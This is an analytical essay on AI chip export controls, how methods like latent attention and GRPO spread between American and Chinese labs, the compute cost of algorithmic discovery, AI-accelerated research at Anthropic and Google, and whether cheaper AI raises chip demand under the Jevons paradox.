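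Latent attention has spread much less among American models. *LLM Architecture Evolution* (2025) lists Meta's Llama 4 and xAI's Grok 2.5 as using grouped-query attention. Raschka's *Attention Mechanism Distribution* counts 65 models out of 101 with that method or a close relative, including open models from OpenAI, Google and Nvidia. With Llama 4, Meta switched to a mixture of experts, the older idea behind V3's largest saving, but did not adopt latent attention, which DeepSeek invented.

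All of these models have open weights. The designs of Claude, GPT-6 and Gemini 4 are secret, so outsiders don't know whether they use latent attention, a better method, or neither.

### Reasoning, from September 2024

Reasoning models began to spread after OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024. OpenAI said that the model improved with more reinforcement learning and more time to think, but it did not explain the training in any detail and hid the model's full reasoning from users. DeepSeek released R1 130 days later, on 20 January 2025, with open weights and a paper that explained the method.

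DeepSeek had been working on reinforcement learning before o1 appeared. Early in 2024 it published Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, as part of a project on mathematics. In the usual method at the time, a second network, often as large as the model itself, learned to predict how well the model would do on a problem, so that the training could reward answers that beat the prediction. GRPO does without this network. The model writes a group of answers to the same problem, and each answer's score is compared with the rest:

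advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

If two of eight answers are right, and right answers score one and wrong ones zero, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The right answers get an advantage of about +1.73 and the wrong ones about −0.58. Training makes the model more likely to produce the steps in the right answers and less likely to produce those in the wrong ones.

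So DeepSeek already had a cheap way to do the training. What it could learn from o1 was that doing a great deal of this training paid off. It was also an inexpensive thing to try. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* puts the cost of turning V3 into R1 at less than $300,000, about 5% of the reported cost of V3. (OpenAI suspected that DeepSeek had also trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models, which would have made the work easier.)

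DeepSeek's method, GRPO, then spread to other labs. *The Foundation Nobody Owns*, a newsletter article, describes it as a default across the field, used well beyond China and in closed models. The claim about closed models is hard to check because their makers rarely say how they train them.

The secret reinforcement learning method reached a competitor in a little over four months, while latent attention, which had been published, took 14 months to appear in Kimi K2. Secrecy mattered less here than how much a lab stood to gain and how easily it could try the idea. Reinforcement learning gave models a new level of ability, and a lab could add it to a base model it already had. Latent attention mainly made inference cheaper, and a lab usually had to wait for a new model to use it.

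Two cases are too few to estimate how fast methods generally spread, and these two are unusual because both methods became famous. If a lab has kept a method to itself, there is no second date to measure from. The dates are also those of public releases, and OpenAI must have had its method working for some time before September 2024. Its private lead was therefore longer than 130 days, though only its own records would show how much longer.

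### Open labs and secretive ones

Allen argues that DeepSeek's discoveries could help American companies more than Chinese ones. American labs can apply the methods in DeepSeek's papers to far more chips than DeepSeek has. He reports that American companies were already adapting the methods in early 2025.

The logic is sound, but it is hard to tell how much American labs have gained. GRPO supports Allen's argument, but latent attention doesn't, at least in the models whose designs are public. In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) found that American company researchers often mention Chinese open models in their papers, but US patents hardly ever do. They suspect that companies leave these models out of patents because of legal caution, which hides some commercial use. However, their figures only cover mentions of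 models, so they would miss a lab that borrowed a method from DeepSeek without mentioning one of its models.

Elsewhere in his report, however, Allen compares AI with the drug industry, where medicines are expensive to develop but cheap to copy. Without patents, companies selling copies would take the market from those that did the research. If AI methods are as easy to copy, a lab with few chips can adopt the methods that work without running the failed experiments itself. Allen saw this as one of the worst outcomes for American AI companies, and it would be a problem for them however many chips they had.

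The leading American labs try to keep their methods from spreading by disclosing little about them. Pilz and colleagues expected this when they relaxed their assumption that everyone benefits equally from new methods. Large investors can afford large teams and attract the best researchers, so they often make discoveries first, and they have a commercial reason to keep them secret. Some, such as Google and Amazon, also design their own chips, which may give them cheaper compute than those who have to buy or rent it. While a discovery stays private, it improves the performance of the lab that made it without making any level of performance easier for others to reach.

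In November 2026, after 11 weeks studying how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain why the company's models were improving more quickly (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). But readers cannot see most of the evidence METR found most informative, which Anthropic removed because it "could accelerate other AI developers" (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). Companies have other reasons to keep data private, and outsiders cannot judge how useful the missing passages would be. Still, Anthropic apparently thinks a competitor could benefit from evidence about its research even without a full recipe, which fits what happened after o1.

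Anthropic has unreleased models, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the faster progress shows up clearly only when these are included. When OpenAI released o1, every competitor learned that large-scale reinforcement learning worked. A lab that uses a strong model only internally reveals much less, so its methods may stay private for longer than OpenAI's did.

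### What secrecy is worth

The equation for the lag between two labs can include a delay in the spread of methods. If the follower learns each of the leader's methods d years late, and r, gE and gC again stand for the compute ratio and the yearly growth of methods and compute, the lag becomes

L = (ln r + d × ln gE) / ln(gE × gC)

With the earlier figures of r = 8, gE = 3 and gC = 4.1, the lag is 9.9 months if methods spread immediately. It grows to 11.7 months with a four-month delay, as with reasoning, and to 19.1 months with a 21-month delay. Each month of secrecy adds only about 13 days to the lag, because the follower keeps adding chips while it waits. The leader would have to keep every method secret for another seven and a half months to increase the lag as much as halving the follower's compute would.

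These large effects make it harder to say what the controls have achieved. If an American lab is a year ahead of a Chinese one, some of that lead may come from methods the Chinese lab hasn't learned yet. Selling the Chinese lab more chips would shorten the lag, but the part due to secrecy would remain unless the lab got enough chips to make up for its less efficient methods. Anyone who ignores private methods will therefore overestimate the effect of the controls.

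If the lab with more chips keeps its methods secret, the substitution argument also weakens, because the lab with fewer chips must improve its own methods just to match the leader's. Secrecy strengthens the multiplier argument's conclusion that the leader stays ahead, but compute alone no longer explains the lead.

Suppose now that both labs have secrets, not only the leader, and that each makes half of the discoveries. Each lab then contributes a 1.73-fold gain a year, and the two gains multiply to a threefold one. Anything a lab does not publish reaches the other a year late.

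| Who publishes | Leader's effective compute relative to follower's | Follower's lag (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Both labs | 8.0 | 9.9 |
| Only the follower | 13.9 | 12.6 |
| Neither lab | 8.0 | 9.9 |
| Only the leader | 4.6 | 7.3 |

The second row is closest to the present arrangement, in which Chinese labs publish and the leading American ones mostly don't. If the follower also stopped publishing, the ratio would return to eight, the ratio of their chips, but both would have worse models than if they had shared. Assuming equal discoveries favors the follower. If it made only a quarter of the discoveries, the ratio would be 18.2 if it alone published and 13.9 if neither did, still well above eight.

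### Why a lab with few chips might keep publishing

The table leaves out the other Chinese labs, so it may make DeepSeek's decision to publish its methods look like a mistake. The labs known to have adopted latent attention are mostly Chinese, and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro uses two efficiency methods that DeepSeek published in 2024. *Part 1* of a newsletter series on DeepSeek's V4 describes Chinese labs as fierce competitors that are starting to resemble departments of one large company. If five small labs each make a fifth of the discoveries and share them, each lab can use them all. A lab that stopped publishing might withhold something from OpenAI, but it would also withhold it from Moonshot and Z.ai, which would then have less reason to share their own results.

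American labs get less of this benefit. Anthropic's redactions kept information from OpenAI and Google as well as from DeepSeek, so each of these companies may spend compute rediscovering what another already knows. The total number of chips in the United States therefore overstates the position of any one American lab.

ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, is the main exception to this openness within China. Azhar and Petrovic describe it as having more money, compute and users than its Chinese competitors. The Chinese company with the most chips is therefore also the most closed, and the leading American labs are similarly closed. This is only a tendency, since Meta released the Llama weights despite having plenty of chips.

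The controls may even have encouraged Chinese openness. Jin and colleagues counted how often developers copied software projects related to language models in order to modify them. Around major American policy announcements, weekly copies rose by 0.143 per project for projects associated with China and by 0.012 for those associated with the United States. Language models were spreading quickly in those years for many other reasons, so the timing is weak evidence that the controls were the cause. According to Hugging Face, DeepSeek's success also led Chinese companies with closed models to invest in open ones.

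Evidence from 2026 on whether Chinese labs will keep releasing their models' weights is mixed. Alibaba kept the weights of Qwen 3.7 Max private in May, then released those of Qwen 3.8 Max in July. Moonshot released Kimi K3 the same month under a stricter licence. Willison explains that larger companies that sell access to models must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. DeepSeek, now partly state-owned, intends to keep its weights open, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*.

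A stricter licence makes it harder to sell access to Kimi K3 but does not stop anyone from studying its design. American labs would lose more if Chinese labs stopped writing detailed papers, which they could do while still releasing weights. If Chinese labs publish partly because they are short of chips, looser export controls might eventually give some of them a reason to become as secretive as ByteDance.

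## How much compute it takes to discover efficient methods

A lab that cannot learn a method from its competitors has to discover it, usually by running experiments. If small experiments are enough, a country short of chips can do its own algorithmic research, and the controls hardly affect that research. If the experiments take thousands of chips, a shortage slows the search for better methods as well as limiting model size, and ingenuity can only partly make up for the shortage.

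### What past discoveries cost

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates the compute used to develop 36 pretraining methods that Meta and DeepSeek used in Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and the models these were based on. For each method, Barnett added up the FLOP used in the experiments of the paper that introduced it and noted how fast the researchers' hardware was.

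A project can need a lot of hardware but very few operations. ZeRO, a way of dividing the contents of memory among many chips during training, took a negligible number of FLOP to develop, but its inventors tested it on hardware as fast as about 50 H100s. Nine of the 36 methods took negligible FLOP to develop. Some of these only do the same calculation faster, so researchers don't have to train a whole model to check that the results are still good.

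The Transformer accounts for most of the efficiency gains that Gundlach's team reconstructed, and it took very little compute to develop. Its inventors trained all the models in their paper on one machine with eight chips, using about 4 × 10^19 FLOP in total. Eight of DeepSeek's H800s could do the same amount of computation in less than four hours.

Barnett then found that researchers could have developed about half of the methods with no more FLOP than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, its 2019 language model. They could also have developed about half with no more than eight H100s. Barnett concluded that limits this strict would not slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival states, which probably have enough hardware already.

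The compute used to discover a new method grew about 2.5-fold a year, though, excluding methods that took negligible FLOP. Computing per dollar grew only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were also spending more. If the trend continues, discovering the median new method of 2028 will take 10^24 FLOP and hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s. Barnett thinks limits at that level might slow progress.

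The export controls have not pushed the best Chinese labs below that level. DeepSeek trained V3 on a cluster with about twice as much hardware, which could do 10^24 FLOP in 15 days.

### Failures and large trials

These figures cover only experiments that researchers published, and mostly ones that worked. Barnett points out that they omit failed attempts and early explorations, so the real cost was higher. (Careful researchers might also have managed with less than the inventors used, so the figures are not a minimum for what the discoveries required.)

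They also omit much of the later testing of whether a method still works in a large model. DeepSeek's published trials of 8-bit training, expert balancing and multi-token prediction took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP by the estimate given earlier, roughly a thousand times the compute used for the original FlashAttention paper. A lab about to commit its whole cluster for two months has good reason to run such trials first.

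Some discoveries take a lot of compute from the start. DeepMind's Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. At about six operations per parameter per token, this one run took 6 × 10^23 FLOP, about 15,000 times as much as all the experiments in the Transformer paper. Kaplan's smaller models had led to the wrong rule for dividing compute between model size and training data, so there may have been no way to be sure of the right rule using much less compute.

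A bigger problem with Barnett's conclusion about export controls is that it depends on whether a lab has enough compute to make a particular discovery. How fast a lab makes progress also depends on how many ideas it can try. A lab with a cluster like the one DeepSeek used for V3 could run about 25 experiments of 10^24 FLOP in a year if it used the cluster for nothing else. A lab with ten times the chips could run 250. Both labs could run any one of these experiments, but if one idea in fifty works, the first would average one discovery every two years and the second would average five a year.

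But a lab does not have to discover most of the methods it uses. Barnett traced 17 of the methods to DeepSeek-V3, and DeepSeek had developed only five of them. Even that probably overstates DeepSeek's share, because developers like to cite their own work. The ability to borrow methods is a better reason than low-compute experiments to think that the controls do little to slow Chinese progress in algorithms, but it holds only as long as others publish. Barnett could not include the secret methods of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which may have taken far more compute to discover.

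Barnett's data also come from a period when the leading labs had plenty of compute. Under a strict limit, researchers would probably run smaller experiments and abandon unpromising ones sooner. They might also look for different methods, such as those that take little compute to develop and are useful mainly in small models. A shortage could therefore leave the number of discoveries about the same but make them less useful for training the largest models.

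### If research compute sets the pace

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, make nearly the opposite assumption, that progress in algorithms depends entirely on the compute available for experiments. If E is algorithmic efficiency, as before, and R is research compute, their equation is

dE/dt ∝ E^(1−β) × R^λ

The left side is the speed at which efficiency improves. The exponent λ determines how much extra compute speeds up the search, and β determines how quickly ideas get harder to find as methods improve. When research compute R grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of efficiency E settles at λ/β times that rate (both measured on a logarithmic scale). If research compute then grows half as fast, efficiency eventually grows half as fast too.

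The three researchers used this to forecast METR's "time horizon", the length of the software tasks that an AI model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take humans. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. OpenAI's spending plans imply that its compute will grow more slowly from about 2028. In the researchers' forecast, slower compute growth slows both training and research, which delays AI systems that can do a month's work from 2029 to 2033.

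As a check, they compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families. Each family used one set of methods, and the time horizon rose fairly regularly with training compute, with a similar slope in both. This supports the part of the model about training, but it isn't evidence that experiments produced the methods, because the methods don't vary within a family.

Whitfill and colleagues use research compute as the only input, partly to keep the model simple, and they call this assumption contestable. Staff numbers and compute grew in the same years, so we can't tell from the steady progress of the past which input was responsible. In an appendix, they add human researchers to the equation, and the forecast stays the same if the research workforce grows as fast as compute.

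Still, the model can be used to estimate how much chips could matter for discovery if nothing else did. Suppose that methods improve threefold a year and compute grows 4.1-fold, as in the earlier examples, and that the growth in compute causes all of the improvement. Then λ/β is ln 3 / ln 4.1, or 0.78. If two labs learn nothing from each other, the ratio of their methods' efficiency is the ratio of their research compute raised to that power. If one lab has eight times as much compute as the other, its methods are about five times as efficient (8^0.78), so it has 40 times the effective compute.

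The smaller lab would be about 18 months behind, compared with 10 months if the two shared every method. The 18 months is the time since the leader had as few chips as the smaller lab has now. Even on the assumption most favourable to the controls, having to discover methods itself adds eight months to the smaller lab's lag, and any methods it learns from others reduce this.

The model implies that if a lab cannot add chips, its own progress will slow each year, because each discovery takes more experiments than the last. Such a lab would come to depend almost completely on methods discovered by others.

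### Exchanging researchers for chips

Barnett's results suggest that a shortage of chips matters little for research, and the model of Whitfill and colleagues makes it decisive. The truth depends on how well researchers can make up for missing compute, for instance by choosing experiments more carefully or by getting more out of small ones. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate this with a standard tool from economics, a production function with a constant elasticity of substitution:

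F = (γ × K^ρ + (1 − γ) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

F is the total research effort, K is research compute, L is researchers' labour, and γ is the weight given to compute. If the elasticity of substitution, σ, is above one, compute and labour are substitutes, and enough researchers can make up for any shortage of chips. If σ is below one, they are complements, so adding researchers helps less and less, and the number of chips sets a ceiling on total effort.

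The table applies the formula, with compute and labour weighted equally, to a lab that has a tenth of a competitor's research compute. Effort is shown as a percentage of the competitor's.

| Elasticity of substitution | Effort with the same number of researchers | Effort with ten times as many researchers | Researchers needed to match the competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 46% | 355% | 2.5 times as many |
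| 1 | 32% | 100% | 10 times as many |
| 0.5 | 18% | 20% | No number is enough |
| Close to 0 | 10% | 10% | No number is enough |

A tenth is a realistic figure. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese labs MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at how four labs (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) responded to changing prices between 2014 and 2024. Compute became far cheaper relative to researchers' salaries, and the labs bought so much more of it that its share of their research spending rose. When buyers spend a larger share of their money on something that is getting cheaper, they are using it in place of other things. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58, which makes compute and researchers good substitutes.

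But researchers may need experiments close to the size of the lab's best models, rather than just compute, because a method that works in a small model can fail in a large one. Whitfill and Wu's second version of the formula therefore divides research compute by the compute used in the lab's training runs. Those runs grew so quickly that a near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to a researcher, even though each operation became cheaper. Compute's share of spending rose anyway, which suggests that labs could not easily replace it with researchers. Under this version of the formula, the same figures therefore imply that compute and researchers are complements.

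The second estimate was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in this model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At an elasticity of zero, extra researchers would not help without extra experiments.

Either number would be a weak basis for policy. The analysis has only 27 observations, one for each lab in each year. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption especially weakens the second version, because it implies that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and they warn that the result "could be badly wrong". The first version has better data, but if it were correct, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the answer. Instead, doing so reversed it.

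Barnett's data offer some support for the first version. The compute used to discover new methods grew 2.5-fold a year, while the compute used in the largest training runs grew about fivefold, so inventors have not needed to increase their compute as fast as the largest runs did. But those figures leave out most of the later tests at scale, which the second version is about.

Even if the second version is right, a small lab could still discover efficient methods, because what matters is its research compute relative to its own training runs. A lab with a tenth of its competitor's chips can run just as many near-frontier experiments if it trains models a tenth of the size. It will run short of research compute if it tries to train models as large as the competitor's, and it may miss methods that help only at a larger scale.

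### When AI agents do the research

All of this treats researchers and chips as separate things. A lab short of chips could hire more people, and export controls do not apply to Chinese graduates. AI agents change this because they are researchers that run on chips. In Whitfill and Wu's model, once an AI system can do a researcher's job, the supply of research labour becomes

L = H + (E × I)/c

where H is the number of human researchers, I is the inference compute that the lab devotes to research, and c is the compute it initially takes to run one AI researcher. If agents come to do nearly all the work, a lab with a tenth of the chips has a tenth of the experiments and also a tenth of the labour. Its research effort is then 10% of its competitor's in every row of the table, whatever the elasticity. Being good at substituting researchers for chips no longer helps when the researchers need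 chips too.

Better algorithms, on the other hand, increase E and so provide more AI researchers without any new chips. DeepSeek's latent attention, which makes inference more efficient, would have this effect. The extra researchers can look for further improvements, and some people expect this cycle to produce an "intelligence explosion", in which progress accelerates without limit. Whitfill and Wu find this plausible with a fixed stock of chips if compute and labour are substitutes. If they are complements, the additional AI researchers end up waiting for experiments. An explosion would then require each discovery to make the next proportional gain easier, which Whitfill and Wu consider unlikely. If discoveries did have that effect, human researchers could set off an explosion without AI.

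AI agents cannot yet do everything a researcher does, which limits how much additional chips can speed up research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) represents research as a large number of tasks that all contribute to the result, some of which only humans can do. Cheaper inference lets a lab use more AI labor on tasks that AI can already handle, but only more capable AI reduces the number of tasks left for people. Until AI becomes more capable, a lab with a huge number of chips may still have to wait for its human staff. The paper's model leaves out the compute needed for experiments, so it probably understates how much chips matter.

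People who study the leading labs disagree about how much more productive labour speeds up progress. Anthropic estimated that its model Mythos had made its employees about four times as productive, but that doubling the overall pace of progress would take roughly ten times that uplift, or a fortyfold increase. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt was very sceptical of the second claim. In his model, the pace of progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45, so a fortyfold increase in labour alone would speed up progress more than sevenfold. Anthropic's estimate implies a labour exponent of only about 0.19, which would mean that the shortage of experiments limits progress much more.

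In a METR note that some colleagues disagree with, Kwa (2026) calculated that coding agents had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. The calculation is based on the researchers adding eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, and it assumes that the code is as good as it was then. Using Greenblatt's exponents, twice the labour makes progress 1.46 times as fast, and it would take 3.5 times the labour to double the speed of progress. Ten times the research compute with the same labour would make progress 2.8 times as fast.

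### What Anthropic's figures reveal

Anthropic published a snapshot of its compute use in September 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that AI-driven research used about 12% of the company's compute for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July. The figure covers only one week, but it indicates that AI-driven work was still a minor use of the company's research chips.

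AI-driven research is a minor use of Anthropic's compute, but it would be a major expense for smaller AI companies. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on compute for research and development in 2025 and $2.7 billion on inference, so research took about 60% of the total. In the third quarter of 2026, as You found, the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure. If research's share had fallen to a third by then and the July figure held for the whole quarter, AI-driven research cost about $400 million that quarter. That is probably more than half of what MiniMax and Z.ai together spent on compute in 2025.

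Running the agents may never take most of a lab's chips. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that a leading company whose research is largely automated will use 5 to 10% of its compute to run AI researchers and 35% for their experiments. If that is right, a shortage of chips will limit a lab's experiments long before it limits how many agents the lab can run. This is only a forecast, but the July figure is consistent with agents taking the smaller share.

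METR's assessment of Anthropic is the best evidence so far that AI labour has begun to speed up AI research. METR estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast on well-defined tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. Lorica reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 times when other labs' models are included. METR also thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

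METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This finding is important for the argument about chips because a shortage of compute for experiments would be such a bottleneck. However, according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the finding. A bottleneck also might not be visible at a company whose compute spending is growing fourfold a year.

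METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that this leaves out the compute used for experiments. If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong incentive to give them more chips to test their extra ideas. Under Greenblatt's exponents, doubling both labour and research compute doubles progress, while doubling labour alone increases it only 1.46 times. After accounting for research compute, Tadepalli attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI.

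Tadepalli's argument relies on what Anthropic had reason to do, so confirming it requires data on research compute. Whether the argument is right matters to Anthropic because its safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the threshold applies only if the cause is plausibly AI and not faster growth in compute or other inputs.

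The distinction matters less for export controls, because agents and experiments both run on chips. On METR's account, Anthropic used chips to get more research labour, and on Tadepalli's, it also used them to run more experiments. Either way, a lab with far fewer chips would find it hard to do the same. But nobody has measured how much slower Anthropic's research would have been with, say, a tenth of the compute. METR's result supports the claim that AI systems now help find better methods, but the claim that discoveries increase in proportion to the number of chips is still an inference from models like Greenblatt's.

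In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose slowing AI development by limiting research on stronger models to 15% of each company's compute from January 2027. They roughly estimate that this would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. The company in their example starts at 64%, so the limit would cut its share about fourfold. A year would be a long delay if research is about to accelerate sharply, but it is far from permanent.

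### Google's different experience

Google has enormous amounts of compute and uses AI in its research, but *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), its October safety report on its new model, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". AI was automating some parts of the work, but humans remained involved.

Argon scored above the trend of Google's internal capability index, and Google credited this to more compute and organisational investment. This is good evidence that more chips lead to better models, but weaker evidence that they lead to better algorithms, because a lab can get a better model by training it longer with the methods it already has. Google's experience also suggests that chips don't automatically lead to discoveries, since a company can have the chips and the agents without its research getting noticeably faster overall.

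Koray Kavukcuoglu, who heads Google's AI lab, DeepMind, gave a different impression a few weeks later. He told the Financial Times on 29 November that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains and faster releases, according to the summary in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026). The safety report came out with the first of four Gemini 4 models that Google released between 13 October and 18 November, so the change may have been recent. The two statements also had different purposes. Google would have faced awkward questions about releasing the model if the safety report had found rapid self-improvement, while an executive discussing a successful series of products has reason to give a more flattering account. The report deserves more weight for the period up to October because it sets out findings, while the interview gives an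 executive's impression.

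## Whether cheaper AI raises the demand for chips

On 27 January 2025, investors cut some $600 billion from Nvidia's value by selling its shares, betting that better algorithms would reduce demand for chips. Fewer chips would also need less electricity, and Axios' *The paradox at the heart of the AI debate* puts energy companies' losses at more than $40 billion. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, expected demand to rise instead. "Jevons paradox strikes again!" he posted that day, predicting that people would use far more AI as it became more efficient.

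Nadella had an interest in calming the market, because Microsoft had put tens of billions of dollars into AI infrastructure. But the economist Nouriel Roubini and energy analysts at Morgan Stanley agreed with him, and supporters of the export controls soon made the same point, reasoning that if efficiency raises the demand for chips, chips must still matter most.

### Coal in 1865

The economist William Stanley Jevons argued in *The Coal Question* that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's coal use. By the 1860s, many people in Britain worried that the country would run out of coal, and some hoped that better engines would make the supply last longer. "The very contrary is the truth", Jevons wrote, in a passage quoted in Michigan Public's *Why the AI world is suddenly obsessed with a 160-year-old economics paradox*. An engine that gets more power out of each tonne of coal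 makes power cheaper, so people use it for jobs that previously cost too much, such as pumping water out of mines. Jevons argued that iron would follow the same pattern. Furnaces that burned less coal would make iron cheaper, and the industry would build so many more furnaces that its total coal use would rise.

Digitopoly's *Artificial Intelligence and the Jevons Paradox* separates two claims in this argument. The weaker claim is that extra use cancels part of the saving, as happens with most things that become cheaper. Economists now call this a rebound effect. The stronger claim, the Jevons paradox, is that the extra use can exceed the whole saving. Jevons thought this happened "as a rule", according to *The Jevons Paradox In Cloud Computing* (2024).

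An economist quoted in Northeastern Global News' *What is Jevons Paradox?* notes that British coal consumption had tripled by 1900. That fits the stronger claim but doesn't prove it, because Britain was industrialising quickly and would have burned more coal even without more efficient engines.

### The condition for chips

Suppose a new method cuts the computing needed for a unit of AI work, such as one answer of a given quality, by a factor of E. If sellers pass on the whole saving, the price of that work also falls by a factor of E. How much more of it people then buy depends on the price elasticity of demand, e, the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by one percent. With a constant elasticity, the amount of work rises by a factor of E^e. Each unit of work needs only 1/E as many chips as before, so total chip use changes by a factor of

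E^e × 1/E = E^(e − 1)

Chip use therefore rises only if e is greater than one. The results for a tenfold gain in efficiency are:

| Price elasticity of demand (e) | AI work bought, compared with before | Chips needed, compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | about a third |
| 1 | 10 times | the same |
| 1.5 | 32 times | 3.2 times |
| 2 | 100 times | 10 times |

At a constant price per chip, spending on chips changes by the same factor. *The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026) proves this condition for spending. It also predicts that demand for AI inference will be elastic, with e above one, because lower prices make new uses worthwhile. This prediction is reasonable, but the paper does not measure the elasticity.

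The formula also assumes that computing is the only cost. Suppose computing makes up 60% of the price of an answer, and the rest covers staff, sales and other costs that better algorithms do not reduce. A tenfold efficiency gain then cuts the price to 46% of its old level, not to 10%. Even with an elasticity of 1.5, people would buy only about 3.2 times as much AI work, and the number of chips needed would fall to about a third of the original number. For chip use to rise, the elasticity would have to exceed about three.

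Competition forces sellers to pass their savings on to customers. The Kent Clark Center's *Coal, AI & Jevons* warns that DeepSeek may have made the AI market much more competitive, which would hurt the profits of large American companies but make a Jevons effect more likely. Nadella could therefore have been right about the demand for chips even if Microsoft's profits fell.

### Cars, computers and workers

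The Economist disputed Nadella's argument in *Tech tycoons have got the economics of AI wrong*, excerpted in The Living Library, objecting that rebound effects are typically too small to cancel the savings. Most of the evidence comes from energy. Someone who buys a more efficient car may drive a little further, but not enough to burn as much fuel as before. If the elasticity of driving were 0.2, doubling a car's efficiency would cut its fuel use by 43%. Demand for food is also inelastic. About 40% of American workers were in agriculture around 1900 and less than 2% are today, because people did not eat enough extra food to keep the rest employed in farming.

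Epoch AI accepted much of this criticism in 2025 but still expected algorithmic progress to increase spending on AI compute. It considered energy a poor guide to AI because the size of a rebound varies so much between markets. More efficient irrigation, for instance, has often led farmers to use more water. Epoch AI looked at computers instead. The economist William Nordhaus found that the inflation-adjusted cost of computing fell more than a trillionfold between 1945 and 2006. Spending on computers still rose from a negligible share of the American economy in 1959 to about 1% in 2000. If falling prices caused that rise, demand for computing must have been elastic.

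After the dot-com crash of 2000, the share fell, although computing kept getting cheaper. By early 2025 it was about 0.6%. Epoch AI suggests the market had become partly saturated, as happened with mobile phones, because a second phone is of little use to someone who already has one. The same could happen to AI once nearly everyone has a model good enough for routine tasks. A method that halved the computing needed for each task would then mostly reduce total computing use.

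Epoch AI thinks AI could escape this pattern because it may be able to replace human labour. Wages account for about 60% of the American economy, a hundred times the share of computing hardware, so AI that could do any job would have a vast market. This is the best reason to expect elastic demand in the long run. But it depends on AI becoming more capable as well as cheaper, because a lower price will not lead firms to replace an accountant with a model that cannot do the job.

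Efficiency gains can also make models more capable, which is called the performance effect. Epoch AI expected latent attention and DeepSeek's method of balancing experts to improve even the largest models, which would give labs a reason to train at greater scale. Distillation, in which a lab trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, mostly gives more people access to existing abilities.

Even so, the performance effect does not always make a larger training budget worthwhile. On Amodei's logarithmic curve, an efficiency gain does not change the number of points that an extra million dollars adds to a score. If every point earns the lab the same amount of money, its most profitable budget does not change either. If revenue instead rises with the square root of effective compute, each point earns more than the last, and a tenfold efficiency gain makes the most profitable budget ten times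 as large. Amodei's claim that labs spend their savings on smarter models therefore depends on what those models can earn.

### Spending up to the autumn of 2026

Nvidia's sales have grown strongly since January 2025, which counts against the investors who sold its shares then. In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, its revenue was $115.8 billion, up from $57.0 billion a year earlier. Data centres accounted for $107.6 billion of it. Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making its products, rose only from 73.4% to 74.8%, so higher mark-ups explain very little of the growth.

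Its largest customers have been building at a similar pace. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together invested more than $210 billion of capital in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). They are expected to invest more than $720 billion in 2026, nearly three times as much as in 2024 (Chang, 2026, *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny*). Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, said in October that demand still exceeded supply (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*).

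Customers have used more AI as its price has fallen. In *Tokens are getting cheaper, but companies are spending even more on AI* (2026), Rogelberg cites an estimate by the consulting firm Bain that the cost of a token halved between December 2024 and December 2025, while token use grew by 450%. Taken at face value, these figures imply an elasticity of about 2.5 and a large Jevons effect.

But token counts are a poor measure of work, because reasoning models and agents use more tokens for each request. Bain's analysts attribute part of the growth to such changes. They also found that companies were moving to newer models instead of keeping the old ones and spending less.

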